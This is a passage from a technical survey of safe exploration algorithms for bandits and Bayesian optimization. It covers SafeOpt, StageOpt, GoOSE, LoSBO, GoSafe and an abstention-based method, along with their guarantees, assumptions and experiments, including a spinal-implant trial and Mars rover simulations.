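They also compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB on real film ratings, with the average rating as the floor. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all met the floor, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, didn't.

Later work uses the same benchmark. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves convergence to the best reachable arm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to whole policies, and its guarantee also covers only the region connected to the starting set. The method adds a safety margin to the constraint. A smaller margin can connect regions that a larger one separates, as lowering the floor did for the nine arms.

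### Testing safety only where it matters

SafeOpt switches between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best arm in it. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separate the two tasks in an algorithm called StageOpt. It first plays the most uncertain expander in each round until the safe set stops growing, then runs GP-UCB inside that set. This separation is convenient when safety and reward are different quantities, such as a patient's comfort and grip strength, because StageOpt doesn't have to compare their uncertainties as SafeOpt does.

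In simulations with 625 arms, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good arm sooner. The 2018 paper also describes a clinical test with one tetraplegic patient, who had a 32-electrode spinal implant. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose electrical stimulation patterns to help the patient grip. It chose no unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. The method assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over time. The test had one patient and no control, so some of the gain could have come from ten weeks of practice.

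Both algorithms may learn far more about safety than they need to. If no reward in the row of nine could exceed 2, a learner who had found that arm 0 yields 2 would have nothing to gain from the other arms. StageOpt would still test them to find the edge of the safe set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm called GoOSE, which adds a safety check to any ordinary learning algorithm:

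1. The ordinary algorithm suggests an arm from an optimistic set, which contains every arm that the learner might still be able to certify.
2. If the arm is already in the safe set, the learner plays it.
3. If not, the learner tests safe arms that could certify the suggested arm, or another arm on the way to it.
4. It continues until it has certified the arm or has shown that it can't do so with error ε. In the second case it removes the arm, and the ordinary algorithm suggests another.

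In the worst case, GoOSE still has to explore the whole reachable set, and its bound on the number of tests is similar to StageOpt's. In practice, it often needs fewer tests. On random functions, its average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's and StageOpt's. The difference was larger in two dimensions than in one because a two-dimensional safe set has a longer edge to explore.

Turchetta and colleagues also simulated journeys across maps with unknown hazards. In 800 artificial worlds, SMDP, an earlier algorithm that explores without a destination, needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find a first safe path. They also used elevation maps of 16 sites on Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees. The table gives the results for GoOSE and SEO, another algorithm that uses the destination, as percentages of SMDP's figures.

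| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples to find the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration journey | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO's journeys used far fewer resources, but it can't guarantee that it will find a safe path if one exists. GoOSE can guarantee this when the path lies inside the reachable set.

### What the learner has to know in advance

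These guarantees depend on limits that the learner must know before it starts. In the row of nine, a learner that assumed neighbours differ by at most 0.2 would certify all nine arms after one pull of arm 0, and it would be right about their safety, but only by luck. A learner that cautiously assumed a limit of 1.5 would stop at arm 2, and one that assumed 2.5 could never leave arm 0.

SafeOpt also needs an upper bound on the reward function's RKHS norm, a measure of how complex the function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that this bound is very hard to derive from practical knowledge. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has instead used rules of thumb for the confidence intervals, which invalidates the safety proof. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025)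 reports that a bound that was too low led to significant safety violations in their experiments.

The published formulas can also give intervals that are too wide to use. In the 2015 paper, the intervals extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where β is at least 300γ·log³(t/δ) and γ measures how much the learner can find out in t rounds. With γ = 1, δ = 0.1 and t = 100, √β is more than 300. Turchetta and colleagues used three standard deviations in their experiments, and they certified arms from the intervals alone because L is hard to estimate. Their results are therefore good evidence of how the method performs, but they don't test the guarantee. Later formulas give much narrower intervals, although Fiedler and colleagues warn that the common ones can still prevent exploration completely.

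Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends only on L and a limit on the noise. If a measurement can be wrong by at most 0.1, a reading of 1.5 means the arm is worth at least 1.4, and the learner can use that figure to certify neighbouring arms as safe. LoSBO was safe in their experiments and found better arms than the standard method on several types of function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. It proposes estimating an upper bound on the norm from the data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

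### Crossing the gap with a lottery

So far the floor has applied to the arm actually played. Suppose it applies instead to the expected reward of a mixture, as in the model of Bahar and colleagues. After testing arm 3, the learner knows that arm 4 is worth at least −0.5. A lottery that picks arm 4 with probability 0.8 and arm 0 with probability 0.2 has an expected reward of at least

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2 = 0,

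so it meets the floor whatever arm 4 turns out to be worth. The learner doesn't need a prior for this, only the limit on the difference between neighbours.

The lottery reaches arm 4 after 1.25 rounds on average. Arm 4 yields 0.2, so arm 5 is worth at least −0.8, and a second lottery can pick arm 5 with probability 2/2.8, or about 0.71. Arm 5 yields 1, which certifies arm 6 as safe, and arm 6 yields 2, which certifies arms 7 and 8. The learner ends up earning 4 a round instead of 2.

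The learner can even skip ahead instead of going step by step. After one pull of arm 0, it knows that arm 8 is worth at least 2 − 8 = −6, so it can hold a lottery that picks arm 8 with probability 1/4. In general, if the safe arm has slack s, a lottery can pick an arm at distance d with probability s/(L·d), or with certainty if that exceeds 1. As long as s is positive and the row is finite, the learner can reach every arm.

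The arms are the same as before, so whether the best one is reachable depends on how the floor is defined as well as on the arms. A floor on the running total would also make the best arm reachable, because three pulls of arm 0 earn 6, enough to cover the worst possible result from arm 8. In both cases somebody may have to accept that result, which a floor on the arm played is meant to prevent.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) reaches separate safe regions while still protecting every trial. Each arm is a way of controlling a robot, and a violation means that the robot enters a dangerous state, such as hitting an obstacle. Unlike SafeOpt, GoSafe assumes that a trial can be interrupted. It first learns the states from which a backup controller can still keep the robot safe. It then tries controllers that it hasn't certified as safe and switches to the backup when the robot is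 about to leave those states. Under suitable assumptions about the robot's dynamics, GoSafe finds the best safe controller overall with high probability, not just the best one connected to the start. The method can't be used when the harm is immediate, or when a trial can't be stopped, as with a drug that the patient has already swallowed.

### When one bad draw is too costly to average out

The lottery between arms 0 and 8 works because the worst possible reward is −6. If arm 8's reward could be arbitrarily negative, no lottery that includes it would guarantee an expected reward of at least 0. *Learning When Not to Learn* examines a problem of this kind, in which a single mistake can lose more reward than any amount of slack can offset.

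In its model, a new case arrives in each round as a point x, given by n numbers. The learner can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit by applying a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. It changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases, and it is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar kind of case. The cases are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The learner can't choose which case comes next, and it learns nothing when it abstains. Regret compares the learner's rewards with those of a learner who always makes the better of the two choices.

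The paper first shows why a learner must look at the case before it experiments. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, and distant cases are common enough to make the average distance infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round, as many bandit algorithms would, then has infinite expected regret. Committing with a fixed probability doesn't help, because even 1% of an infinite expected loss is infinite.

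Caution can't keep regret low if every case is far from the origin. Suppose L = 1 and there are 1,000 rounds, each with a case at distance 1,000. If committing is always worth 1, a learner who always abstains loses 1,000 in total. If committing is worth 1 − ‖x‖, a single commitment loses 999. The learner can't tell which is true without committing, so no rule has low regret in both situations.

When some cases are closer, the paper's algorithm uses distance to decide when to try:

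1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds, and divide it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. Abstain whenever a case falls outside all these cubes.
3. If a case falls inside a cube, commit unless past results from that cube show that committing is harmful. They do so if the average reward there is still negative after adding a margin for noise and another for differences within the cube.

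The learner is therefore pessimistic about distant cases and optimistic about near ones. With 10,000 rounds and one-dimensional cases, the ball extends 9.2 units in each direction and contains about 400 intervals, each 0.046 wide. The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the loss from learning inside the ball. The second counts the cases outside it, each of which loses at most 1. For any fixed distribution of cases, regret per round goes to zero as T grows, because the ball eventually includes almost all of them.

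The paper tests the cautious algorithm on one-dimensional cases for up to 500,000 rounds. When distant cases were rare, a standard bandit algorithm also did well, even if committing on them was harmful. When distant cases were common and committing on them was harmful, only the standard algorithm had enormous losses. To make distant cases common, the paper drew cases from a Cauchy distribution, which puts about 4.8% of them outside a ball of radius ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1. If committing is always worth 1, abstaining on those cases loses about 24,000 over 500,000 rounds.

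The guarantee is of little use for short runs. A learner who always abstains never loses more than T, and for one-dimensional cases the first term of the guarantee falls below T only after about 25 million rounds, ignoring constants and with L + σ² = 1. Convergence is slower with more dimensions. The learner also has to know L and the noise level in advance, and the cases must keep coming from the same distribution.

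The rule protects individuals less than a per-round floor does. Inside the ball, the learner commits on kinds of case that it has never tried, and with L = 1 and 500,000 rounds, one such commitment could lose about 13. The ball grows with T, so a learner with a longer run ahead may do more harm in a single round. This makes sense if later gains can make up for the loss, but they cannot make up for a fatal mistake in surgery, one of the paper's own examples of irreparable harm. The paper concedes that, in its model, any given error stops being catastrophic once T is large enough, and suggests studying situations that the learner can never leave.
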